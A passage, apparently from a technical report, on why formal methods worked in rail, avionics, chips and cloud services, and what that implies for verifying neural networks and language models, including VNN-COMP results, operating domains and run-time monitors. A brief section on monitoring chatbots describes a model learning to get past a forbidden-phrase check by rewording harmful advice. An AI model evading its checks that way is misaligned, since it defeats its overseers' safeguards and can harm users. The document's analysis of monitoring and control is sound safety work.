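Other projects have used automated proof on designs that changed often. Intel ran a selection of its proofs every night and all of them every week, because engineers kept changing the processor. The avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins applied model checking to software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that the company checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. The design sometimes changed every day, and by the end of the project the developers themselves were checking the properties after every change.

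RATP had a similar experience with its PERF proofs of suppliers' software. Bonvoisin describes checking a new version as "push button". AWS used formal verification specifically to make change safer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) describes this for the authorization engine, which decides who may do what and runs a billion times per second. Its maintainers had to ensure that each change did only what they intended and did not alter results for existing users.

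In these cases the design changed faster than the requirements. Intel reorganises its circuits from one processor to the next, but new processors still have to run old programs. Miller therefore recommends writing properties that do not depend on the design's internal structure. When a requirement changes, a person still has to work out the new one and write it down. Stable requirements therefore help, but a stable design matters much less once proof is largely automatic. Frequent design changes can even be a reason to automate proof.

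### Programs that are easy to analyse

Matra wrote the Line 14 safety program as a single sequence of steps, and Astrée's designers built it for a restricted family of C programs. Intel did not adapt its processors in this way. According to Kaivola and colleagues, formal verification often has little influence on design, and designers optimise so heavily that the circuits are "almost wrong".

A circuit has a fixed size and cannot request more memory while running, advantages that software developers create by restricting their programs. Intel could verify most execution units directly by symbolic simulation. Control logic with a lot of feedback was harder, and engineers had to write invariants for it.

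Rockwell Collins used a model checker on an unmanned aircraft component that calculated commands for six control surfaces from a matrix of floating-point numbers. The model checker could not handle these numbers, so the engineers converted them to a simpler, less precise form. They found five design errors, but because the conversion made the analysis unsound, they could not show that no others remained.

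The same company compared the hours it spent proving two of its processors. The AAMP5 had 209 instructions and worked on several at once. The AAMP-FV had 80 instructions and a simpler design intended for verification, though the company never manufactured it. The hours per proved instruction fell from 308 to about 38.

Simpler design was only one of several causes of the fall in hours per instruction. Engineers proved 11 instructions in the first project and 57 in the second, so the initial work added more to the first project's average. If the first project had spread that work over 57 instructions, with the same proof effort for each, it would have averaged about 118 hours per instruction. The rest of the fall came from simpler design, reused proofs and more experienced engineers.

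Developers can also verify only part of a system. Miller says that every system his company examined had large parts that used only Booleans, short lists of options and a few small integers. Developers could sometimes move a difficult calculation out of such a part and pass in only its result. So only the part being analysed has to be simple enough for the tools to handle, and developers need not have designed the system with proof in mind.

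### A train can stop

Formal methods can succeed in a system that has no safe state to fall back on. A stopped train is normally safe, so Line 14's coded processor could respond to an error by applying the brakes. An aircraft in flight has no such option, and Intel's processor would pass a wrong quotient to the next calculation, but Airbus and Intel both succeeded with formal methods.

Matra had less software to prove because a train that never moves satisfies the requirement not to pass its limit. Matra could therefore prove safety without proving that the service would run well. Woodcock and colleagues report that the safety-critical part developed with B was only about a third of the software on both Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle.

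On an aircraft, losing a software function can itself be dangerous. A metro train whose software shuts down after an overflow delays its passengers, but the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after such a shutdown. A proof that no run-time error can occur is therefore especially valuable to Airbus.

### Someone who demands or accepts proof

RATP required proof for Line 14, whereas aviation authorities accepted it from Airbus without requiring it. Neither a customer's requirement nor a regulator's acceptance explains the success at Intel and AWS, so formal methods can succeed without an outside demand for proof.

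Acceptance is harder to do without. Intel needed no regulator's permission to drop tests, but its own project leaders had to agree. Airbus also had to convince an outside authority, or it would have paid for both the proofs and the unit tests. A firm that uses proof only to find more errors doesn't need acceptance. Rockwell Collins, for example, could check its cockpit display designs early and still run the usual tests.

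Requirements to use formal methods can work well when an authority sets them. Some security standards demand more than the safety standards for trains and aircraft. In the 1990s, a British bank and its development partner created Mondex, an electronic cash card, and chose to have it certified at the highest security level then available in Europe. That level required a formal security policy and a proof that the design obeyed it. Woodcock and colleagues report that the proof revealed a flaw in a minor protocol, which the developers corrected. Mondex received its certificate in 1999, and the required testing found no errors in any part that had been formally analysed.

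Rules that merely permit formal methods have had less effect, as the slow uptake of DO-333 showed. Signalling firms also responded differently to the same rules. From 2002, French regulations required urban rail systems to have an independent assessor and a completely transparent safety demonstration. Siemens and Alstom used B for train control, but according to Bonvoisin, no supplier used it to develop computerised interlockings.

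### Enough use to repay the effort

Formal methods have high initial costs, for tools, training and the first models. Call this cost F. Suppose that checking each release costs t by testing and p by proof, where p is lower. Proof becomes cheaper overall when the number of releases exceeds

F / (t − p)

If F is 24 person-months, t is 4 and p is 1, the firm breaks even after eight releases. These can come from one long-lived product or from several short-lived products that share tools and models.

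Line 14's software ran for a little over 25 years, and Airbus supports its aircraft for decades. Siemens also reused its methods on later lines. The Roissy shuttle's safety software had almost twice as many lines of Ada code as Line 14's, but its interactive proof took 4.6 person-months, compared with 7.1 for Line 14.

Intel develops a new processor design in two to three years, so it cannot rely on one design lasting for decades. Instead, it reuses verification work, and later projects used parts of what engineers wrote for the Pentium 4. AWS can spread the cost of a proof over a very large number of customers.

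One early project benefited from formal methods on its first product. In 1986 the British chip maker Inmos began developing the floating-point unit of its T800 processor conventionally, then started a formal development alongside. Woodcock and colleagues report that the formal development finished at least three months earlier, when each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. This is unusually good evidence because the two developments were of the same unit and ran at the same time. Users later found two bugs in the unit's microcode, one introduced by a translation program and the other by a manual optimisation.

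Long product life also has a drawback, because a product may outlast its tools and equipment. Airbus had to replace Caveat when it became obsolete. RATP expected the ordinary computers in its new interlockings to last at most 20 years, and the software tied RATP to a single supplier. Bonvoisin gives both problems at RATP as reasons for returning to relays and adapting PERF to check relay diagrams.

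### Tools and lasting partnerships

RATP, Airbus, Intel and AWS all used tools that somebody supported for years. RATP developed the industrial version of B's tools with the French railways, a public research institute, GEC-Alsthom and the software company Steria. Airbus worked for years with CEA, AbsInt and the designers of Astrée. Such partnerships are not necessary, however, since Intel and AWS developed much of their tooling themselves.

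Mondex is an exception because its developers wrote a 200-page proof by hand. Woodcock and colleagues cite a 1993 survey of 12 industrial cases, which concluded that tools were neither necessary nor sufficient. By 2009, however, they considered it almost inconceivable that an industrial project would proceed without tools. Hand proof would not have been practical for Line 14's 27,800 obligations or Intel's nightly checks.

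One of the few published failures comes from Rockwell Collins. Before its work on processors, the company tried to specify a small operating system in a formal language called RAISE. The language required a lot of training, and the tools could check only syntax and types. With NASA's support, the company then worked with the research institute SRI and used a better tool to prove processor instructions correct. The comparison is imperfect because the problem had also changed, but the company and its industry were the same.

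Later users may need less support than the pioneers did, because an engineer who wants to run Astrée today does not have to help design it. Tools also have to fit the way people already work. Many AWS engineers struggled with the mathematical language TLA+, so in 2019 the company began developing P, a language in which they describe a system as communicating state machines. Rockwell Collins automatically translated its engineers' existing design diagrams, so the engineers did not have to learn a new notation or maintain a second model.

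The table separates some conditions that people often treat as one:

| Condition | Line 14 | Airbus | Success without it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment that engineers can describe | Track data with stated properties | Sensor ranges and flight-time limit | None of these cases | Looks necessary |
| Precise requirements | Formal model | Function contracts and the C standard | None of these cases | Necessary |
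| Stable design | Program unchanged for 18 years | Analyses repeated after changes | Intel, Rockwell Collins | Helpful |
| Program designed for analysis | Single sequential task | Restricted C | Intel | Helpful |
| Safe state | Stopped train | None in flight | Airbus, Intel | Helpful |
| Outside demand for proof | RATP's tender | None | Airbus, Intel, AWS | Helpful |
| Acceptance of proof in place of tests | Customer and authorities | Aviation authorities | Only where tests continued | Looks necessary for replacing tests |
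| Long product life | Over 25 years | Decades | Intel, Inmos | Helpful if it spreads the cost |
| Outside tool partnership | RATP, Matra and toolmakers | CEA, AbsInt and others | Intel, Mondex | Helpful |

### What practitioners report

Surveys cover more projects than these few cases, but their organisers mostly questioned people who already had an interest in formal methods. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects in 2007 and 2008. The results were favourable:

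| Effect on | Improved | Worsened | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Three-quarters of respondents to Woodcock and colleagues' survey said they would use similar methods again, and the rest said they might. Certification standards applied to only 30% of the projects, which is further evidence that formal methods do not depend on regulation. But Woodcock and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and acknowledge that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably under-represented. More than half of the projects also reported no effect on cost or had no cost data, so it is less certain that formal methods saved money than that respondents liked using them.

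Davis (2013) interviewed 31 people at nine organisations in American aerospace for *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*. She chose organisations and individuals with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, and 11 of the 31 worked at her own company, Rockwell Collins. Eighteen people said that their organisation's use of formal methods had increased over the previous five years.

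The interviewees gave 120 answers about barriers. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, a poster on the same study, counts 27 about education, 20 about tools, 11 about certification and only six about cost. Four answers were about the lack of certification credit and another four about uncertain requirements. Davis concluded that a decision by top management could overcome most of the barriers outside education and tools, and suggested that customers require formal methods in contracts.

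*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, a larger survey by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, had similar results. They invited 170 prominent specialists, and 130 replied. When asked what limited industrial adoption, 71.5% chose engineers' lack of training and 66.9% chose the limitations and poor maintenance of academic tools. Fewer chose poor integration with certification (46.9%) or high cost without an immediate benefit (26.9%).

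About 59% of these experts expected formal methods to bring a profit in the medium and long term, and 15% expected one immediately. Nearly all of them (97%) thought that formal methods would definitely or probably make long-term maintenance easier, which agrees with the experience of Intel and RATP. But these were opinions from people who had often devoted their careers to the subject, and a manager who had rejected formal methods as too expensive was unlikely to be on the list.

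More recent evidence has the same weakness. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, describes uses well beyond safety-critical systems, including ASML's chip-making machines. They chose the applications and testimonies based on their own expertise. The paper shows that formal methods have spread to new industries, but not how often firms have tried them and given up.

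### How far can a few successes support a general rule?

One sound example of success without a condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary. Formal methods succeeded at Airbus without a safe state and at Intel without a safety regulator, so neither condition is necessary.

The opposite conclusion is much weaker. Every successful case here had an environment that engineers could describe, but formal methods might succeed without one in another industry. The argument for precise requirements is stronger because it does not depend on examples. A proof needs a precise statement to prove, even if that statement comes from a programming language instead of the engineers.

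Showing that a set of conditions is sufficient is harder still. Suppose 1,000 firms have stable requirements and ten of them succeed with formal methods. A study of only those ten would find stable requirements every time but miss the 990 firms for which stable requirements were not enough.

Two successes are also not enough to tell which of their shared conditions mattered. If Line 14 and Airbus share six favourable conditions, any of 63 combinations of them could explain both results equally well. The Intel and AWS cases rule out many of these combinations, but they differ from trains and aircraft in too many ways to isolate the right one.

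Another condition, missing from the usual lists, may be that whoever invests in proof gains directly from it. Airbus paid for the tests that proof replaced. RATP would have had to deal with any accident on its line, and Intel and AWS bear much of the cost of their own errors. To test this, researchers would need records from firms that considered formal methods and rejected them, but such firms rarely publish their reasons.

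## Which of these conditions do learned AI systems lack?

The successes in rail, avionics, chips and cloud services all had precise requirements and an environment that engineers could describe, and learned AI systems often lack at least one of these. Engineers train a neural network on examples, such as photographs labelled "obstacle" or "clear track", instead of writing down how it should reach its answers. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, until the outputs fit the examples. The trained network is still a program that follows exact instructions, so a tool can in principle prove things about it.

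How much is missing depends on the system. A control network may turn a few sensor readings into a command. A perception network processes an image made of thousands of numbers or more. A large language model accepts almost any text, and an agent built on one can also act, for example by running commands on a computer.

| Condition | Control network | Perception network | Language model or agent |
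|---|---|---|---|
| Environment that engineers can describe | Usually, as sensor ranges | Pixel values, but not the scenes behind them | Possible texts, but not the situations behind them |
| Precise requirements | For many safety properties | For robustness, but not for the task itself | For a few narrow properties |
| Program that tools can analyse | Yes, if small | Sometimes | Not at full size |
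| Proof that engineers can repeat after a change | Often | At a high cost | No full-size proof to repeat |

Whether a system has a safe state, a long service life and a customer who demands proof depends on the product, so a learned system can have them.

### No formula for an obstacle

Suppose a railway wants a camera system that recognises obstacles on the track. Its specification would have to define, for every possible array of pixel values, whether the picture shows an obstacle. Engineers can collect pictures of fallen trees, cows and parked cars, but they cannot write a formula that accepts all such pictures and rejects those of shadows and plastic bags. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about dogs and cats in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and adds that if we could write such a definition, we probably wouldn't need the network.

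The door requirement, doors = open ⇒ speed = 0, works because the program has a variable for each part of it. Whether there is an obstacle is a fact about the world, and the program's only variable for it is the network's own output. A specification that used this output would make the network correct by definition. Airbus's engineers had a milder version of this problem with the ground spoilers, but they found an independent definition of "flying".

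"Be helpful" is even harder to specify than "detect obstacles on the track". People usually agree on whether a picture of the track shows an obstacle, so engineers can at least label test pictures correctly. But people often disagree about whether a reply is helpful, and the answer can depend on facts the model doesn't have. For example, the correct adult dose of a medicine can be dangerous advice if the user is asking about a child but hasn't said so.

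Control networks are easier to specify, because engineers can often state a requirement directly in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, a collision-avoidance network must not indicate that the way is clear.

For perception networks, engineers fall back on properties that do not define the task, most commonly local robustness. Given one picture that the network classifies correctly, local robustness requires the same answer for every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. Bollig also mentions fairness, such as requiring a network to ignore sensitive characteristics when it decides who gets credit or a job.

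### Weights that match no requirement

DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements, but they can't do this for a neural network's weights. Two small networks from Bollig's lecture notes illustrate why. Each has two inputs, three neurons and one output. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

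The first network has only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and it computes

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The last two terms together equal y, and the first adds x − y if x is larger. The network therefore returns the larger of its two inputs, and an engineer can explain what each weight is for.

The second network has the same layout but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. Its output is close to the larger number for some inputs (3.049 for 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9), but for −5 and −3 it returns 0.07 instead of −3. Its last step adds non-negative amounts to 0.07, so it can never return less. No single weight is wrong, and none of them implements "return the larger number". This network has nine weights and one constant, while a perception network may have millions.

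Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because such a network's behaviour lies in its weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. The code that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and checks whether the sum is negative. A single input will usually execute every statement and take both branches of that check. MC/DC adds nothing, because the decision has only one condition. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network would be useless, but the same tests would almost certainly reach the same coverage.

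Engineers could state rules for Line 14's track data, but nobody has such rules for individual weights. Testers could instead record which neurons are on during each test. With 300 neurons there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to test, and no requirement specifies what the system should do in any of them.

### What the railway standards say about AI

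CENELEC's railway software standard, EN 50716, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning in its table of techniques for designing software architecture. At Basic Integrity, the lowest level, the standard makes no recommendation for or against using them.

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment that adds more guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. Much of it concerns AI tools that help people develop software, rather than learned functions that run on the train. BSI, the British standards body, says the amendment should make clear that the table does not strictly apply to these tools. It should also give examples of possible uses of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. A supplier who wants to use a neural network to detect obstacles at SIL 4 therefore gains no new route to approval.

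### How a tool proves something about a network

Proof tools for networks use abstract interpretation, as Astrée does for C code, and they meet the same loss of precision. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Let x lie between 0 and 2. The output y rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is 0 to 1.

A tool that calculates only with intervals finds that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1. It therefore bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is three times as wide as the true one because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. Both depend on the same x, so the first can reach 2 only when the second is 1.

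Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a better method that keeps x in the formulas. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is simply x. The second neuron is undecided, because x − 1 can be positive or negative, so the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

s(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2

The tool can choose any slope s from 0 to 1. Subtracting from x gives

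x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − s(x − 1)

With s = 0, the upper bound is x, which can be as large as 2. With s = 1, the upper bound is x − (x − 1) = 1, so the tool finds the exact range, 0 to 1. Newer tools search for good slopes automatically.

In larger networks, straight lines are often not enough, and the tool has to split the problem into cases. If x ≤ 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. If x ≥ 1, it is on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Each case is exact, but every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every such network.

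Retraining can undo all this work. Suppose it changes the weight of the second neuron slightly, so that the network computes

y = ReLU(x) − 0.9 × ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2 the output is now 1.1, so the proved limit of 1 no longer holds. In a conventional program, engineers can usually confine a change to a few functions and repeat only the proofs that depend on them. Retraining may change every weight, which invalidates every proof and test result. The proofs are automatic, so engineers can rerun them, as Intel did every week, but this is practical only if each run is quick.

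### Collision avoidance with 300 neurons

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was the first well-known case. Its developers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that gave the best advice for each situation, and they worried that certified aircraft computers would not have room for it. To replace it, they trained 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

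Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that simulation cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

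Their tool, Reluplex, puts off splitting a neuron into cases for as long as it can. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often turned out to be decided already. Some of the results were:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
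| With a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| With a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | No answer |

The developers accepted the 35 violations because they had trained the networks to favour the advice they had just given, so a network that had already advised a turn might continue to advise it. Trying to prove the requirement revealed that it was wrong, just as formal specification exposed mistaken requirements in other industries.

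The proofs were slow, with one property of a single network taking 50 hours. They were also not strictly sound, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but left a full guarantee of soundness for later work, so the results would not have met DO-333's definition of a formal analysis.

ACAS Xu was also unusually well suited to proof because it had only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and its developers already had a table of good answers. A camera system lacks both a small set of physically meaningful inputs and a table of good answers.

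### What the tools can prove today

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, but tools now have about two minutes for each.

In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it settled 3,164 out of 3,373, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The two totals are not directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems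 to 24.

A rate of 94% makes the field look more advanced than it is. The teams vote on which problems count in the main track, so problems that most tools cannot attempt are likely to drop out. But the people who propose the problems sometimes remove the easy ones.

The largest network in both years was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 colour values to change slightly. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, with at most 100 for each set, so it must have scored at least 44 on VGG16 and settled some of the 18 problems. But counterexamples earn as many points as proofs, so the score doesn't show that it proved anything about a network this large.

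Even on much smaller networks, making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. One set of problems uses classifiers that researchers trained specially to make proof easier. The best of them for small changes, of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0%, the tool could also prove that no such change would alter the answer. When the allowed change rose to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. An obstacle detector that misclassified about four in ten images would be of little use to a railway, even if it were robust.

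Memory also limits the tools. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a layer with about 1.07 billion weights by dividing the work between two processors, which halved the memory each needed. They were testing memory use and did not prove a useful property. On deeper networks, the technique had to fall back on intervals in places, and with six layers some bounds were off by more than 700. A different way of sharing the weights kept the bounds exact but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

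The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The tool Agate had 955 such results, many of them because of a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems and had no such results. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

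Rounding is another difficulty. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Many tools analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers, but it runs on rounded ones. An aviation authority would expect a tool for networks to allow for rounding, as Astrée does.

### Why language models are out of reach

Language models are transformers, a type of network with more complicated calculations than ReLU. VNN-COMP includes a set of problems for transformers that classify images. These networks were reduced to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights so that the tools had a chance of verifying them, whereas large language models have billions of weights. The reduced networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

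The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a 2026 paper on verifying language models, explains that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model has to try every input. A tool that examines the weights could cover many texts at once, but someone still has to define which texts it should cover, and "all texts in which somebody asks for medical advice" is as hard to define as "all pictures of an obstacle".

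The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP shows what researchers can now verify about language. It concerns questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?", which a chatbot in the European Union must answer truthfully. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 neurons decides whether the sentence is such a question. Researchers generate rewordings of a question, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use a tool to try to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as such a question.

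Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A user may also word the question in a way that falls outside the box. And after recognising the question, the chatbot must still answer it truthfully.

### A regulator's interest in proof

Aviation authorities have considered whether proofs about networks could count as evidence. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study on using formal methods for learning assurance, the part of EASA's AI plans meant to establish confidence in how a system was trained and what it learned. EASA later said the study had identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives for AI.

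The case study was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins also submitted three networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, with between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. Ladner and colleagues describe three properties to be verified. A small error in the sensor readings should not change the estimate much. When a reading changes, the estimate should move in the right direction, so more wear, for example, should never increase it. And when the readings lie within certain ranges, the estimate should lie within a certain range as well.

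An engineer would want a network to satisfy all of these properties, but none of them defines the correct remaining life. The first two apply only near particular points in the test data, so proving them doesn't cover the whole operating domain. ForMuLA was a research partnership, not a product certification, so it shows that a regulator is interested in such evidence but not that one has accepted it in place of tests.

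### Do the provable properties matter?

Supporters of network verification can point out that formal methods have always proved narrow properties, such as the absence of run-time errors. For a control network, such a property may be the one that matters most. Proving that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead rules out one of its most dangerous mistakes. Other VNN-COMP problems involve checking whether a controller keeps a system within safe limits from every state in a given region.

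Critics reply that the important properties in perception and language cannot be written down, so researchers prove the ones they can formalise. A robustness proof covers only pictures that are almost identical to a test picture, for example within 2/255 per pixel, and the next pedestrian on a real track will differ from every test picture by far more than that. This problem is harder to fix than the missing requirements for the 737 MAX or the Cambrian line, which engineers could write as soon as they noticed the omission. Nobody can write a formula for the requirement that an obstacle detector should detect obstacles, even though everyone already knows it.

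Researchers have a partial workaround for this with images. They train a second network to generate pictures from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle and some values that vary the surroundings. A tool can then check that the perception network's estimate matches the distance used to generate the picture. This defines "a vehicle 20 metres away" exactly, but only for pictures the generator can produce. A real camera may deliver others, with snow on the lens or a vehicle of an unfamiliar shape, and there is no proof that the generator covers them.

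The supporters have the better argument for small control networks, and the critics have the better argument for perception, where a proof can supplement tests but not replace them. For language models, the critics are right that "be helpful" is too vague to prove, but "never delete a file outside this folder" is precise enough. That rule applies to an agent's commands, though, so ordinary software can check each command before it runs, without a proof about the model.

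## Which of the missing conditions can be engineered for AI systems?

Engineers can supply some of the missing conditions by adding something around a network without changing the network itself. For example, ordinary software can stop an agent from deleting files outside its folder, without any proof about the model. If engineers cannot fully describe an environment, they can limit where the system operates.

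### Limiting where a system works

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about railways, gives an example from manufacturing, where a network is used to detect defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on each photograph's brightness, its rotation (−30° to +30°) and the position of the workpiece (up to 5 millimetres off). Engineers can then test the network within these limits and reject any photograph outside them.

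An operating domain makes test results more relevant to later use, but it does not replace the missing specification, because its limits do not define a defect. A bright, straight, well-centred photograph may still show a kind of crack that was in none of the training examples.

Experts usually write the operating domain by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to derive it from data instead. This could reveal limits the experts overlooked, but only for recorded conditions. For example, if the data contain no temperatures, the derived domain cannot exclude frost.

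The German research project safe.trAIn aimed to build a safety case for a driverless regional train on open track, a much less controlled environment than a factory because fallen trees and animals can block the line. Line 14 avoids most such obstacles because it runs in tunnels and has platform doors. The project's *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) called the safety of driverless trains on unrestricted track generally unsolved. It also found no safety standard that described how to develop safety-critical machine learning.

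*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies one method to the train's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Engineers start from known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrongly labelled training images, problems with artificial images and a lack of robustness. They turn each weakness into verifiable requirements and collect evidence for each requirement, which gives an assessor something definite to check. But the argument is only as complete as the list of weaknesses, and no proof connects the requirements to the train's safety in the way that refinement connects a B specification to its code.

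Operating domains are already common for driverless cars. An operator can keep its cars on streets it has mapped and take them off the road in fog, and a regulator can impose its own limits. These restrictions help only if the car detects when it is about to break them. It can compare its position with a map, but that check won't detect overnight roadworks that make a permitted street unfamiliar.

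Some limits are easy to monitor because a separate instrument, such as a thermometer or a satellite receiver, measures them. Noticing that a picture is unlike anything in the training data is harder. Software can measure how unusual a picture is and reject those that seem too unusual, but it will also reject some ordinary ones. Suppose a train's computer checks ten pictures a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000. If every rejection stops the train, it will stop about every 17 minutes. Waiting for several rejections in a row would prevent some of these stops but delay the response to a real problem.

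An operating domain can also change because of the system in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of people who get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A million safe miles driven before that change would then be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe.

### A monitor that brakes the train

A run-time monitor can supply a precise specification and a safe state for a network that has neither. The monitor is a simple component that checks the network during operation and can override it. Engineers prove the monitor and its fallback correct without having to prove anything about the network.

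Suppose a network drives a train that must not pass a certain point. A train with speed v and deceleration b needs v² / (2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres. The obvious rule for the monitor is to brake whenever

speed² / (2 × deceleration) > distance left

The invariant to prove is that the stopping distance never exceeds the distance left. Braking preserves it because v² falls by 2b with every metre the train travels, so the stopping distance and the distance left both fall by one metre. When the train comes to rest, the distance left is therefore zero or more.

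However, an attempt to prove the whole monitor correct would fail, because the monitor brakes only after the invariant has been broken. Suppose a train needs 200 metres to stop, and the monitor, which checks every half second, finds exactly 200 metres left. It does not brake. At the next check the train has 190 metres left but still needs 200, so it overruns by 10 metres.

The monitor therefore has to look ahead. Let D be the distance left and a the train's greatest possible acceleration. Let T be the longest time from one check until the brakes take hold after an order at the next check. The monitor should brake unless

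vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b) ≤ D

The first two terms are the furthest the train can travel in time T, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it can reach by then. With T = 2 seconds and a = 1 metre per second squared, the train in the example needs 40 + 2 + 242 = 284 metres. If it starts with enough room, it will now always stop in time, even if the network accelerates as hard as it can.

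Line 14 divided the work in a similar way. The software that controlled where the train stopped at a platform was not safety-critical, because the proved software kept the train within its limit. A neural network could take over the driving without weakening the proof, as long as it could not interfere with the proved software.

An aircraft cannot fall back on braking, so it needs a second, simpler controller that can fly it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design for this case, the black-box simplex architecture. A monitor lets the advanced controller continue only if the simple one could still recover after the next steps. The monitor therefore has to predict only a short time ahead, and it doesn't have to assess whether the advanced controller is flying well.

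### What the monitor has to trust

The proof about the train assumes that the brakes achieve the deceleration b. If wet leaves on the rails halve it, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second rises from 200 to 400 metres. Engineers could design for the lower value, but trains would then have to run further apart on dry days too. The monitor also relies on its speed reading, which may be wrong if it comes from a slipping wheel.

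The distance left, D, is the most difficult input. If it comes from a signalling system, the monitor can use the same kind of data as Line 14. If a camera network must find an obstacle and D is the distance to it, missing a tree makes D too large. The train will then hit the tree even though the monitor works exactly as proved. A radar could provide a second measurement, but heavy snow might affect both sensors.

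A monitor also needs something it can measure, early enough to act. Harmful advice from a chatbot meets neither condition, because harm is as hard to define as helpfulness. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a rule that a model must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

Developers can use something measurable as a stand-in for harm, such as whether a reply contains a forbidden phrase, but a model trained to satisfy this check may learn to give the same advice in other words. Developers can also have a second language model judge the replies, which may catch many bad ones. But this second model is also a network without a specification, so the system lacks the simple, proved component that made the train's monitor trustworthy.

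### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to predict harms that a monitor cannot measure directly. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification within the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

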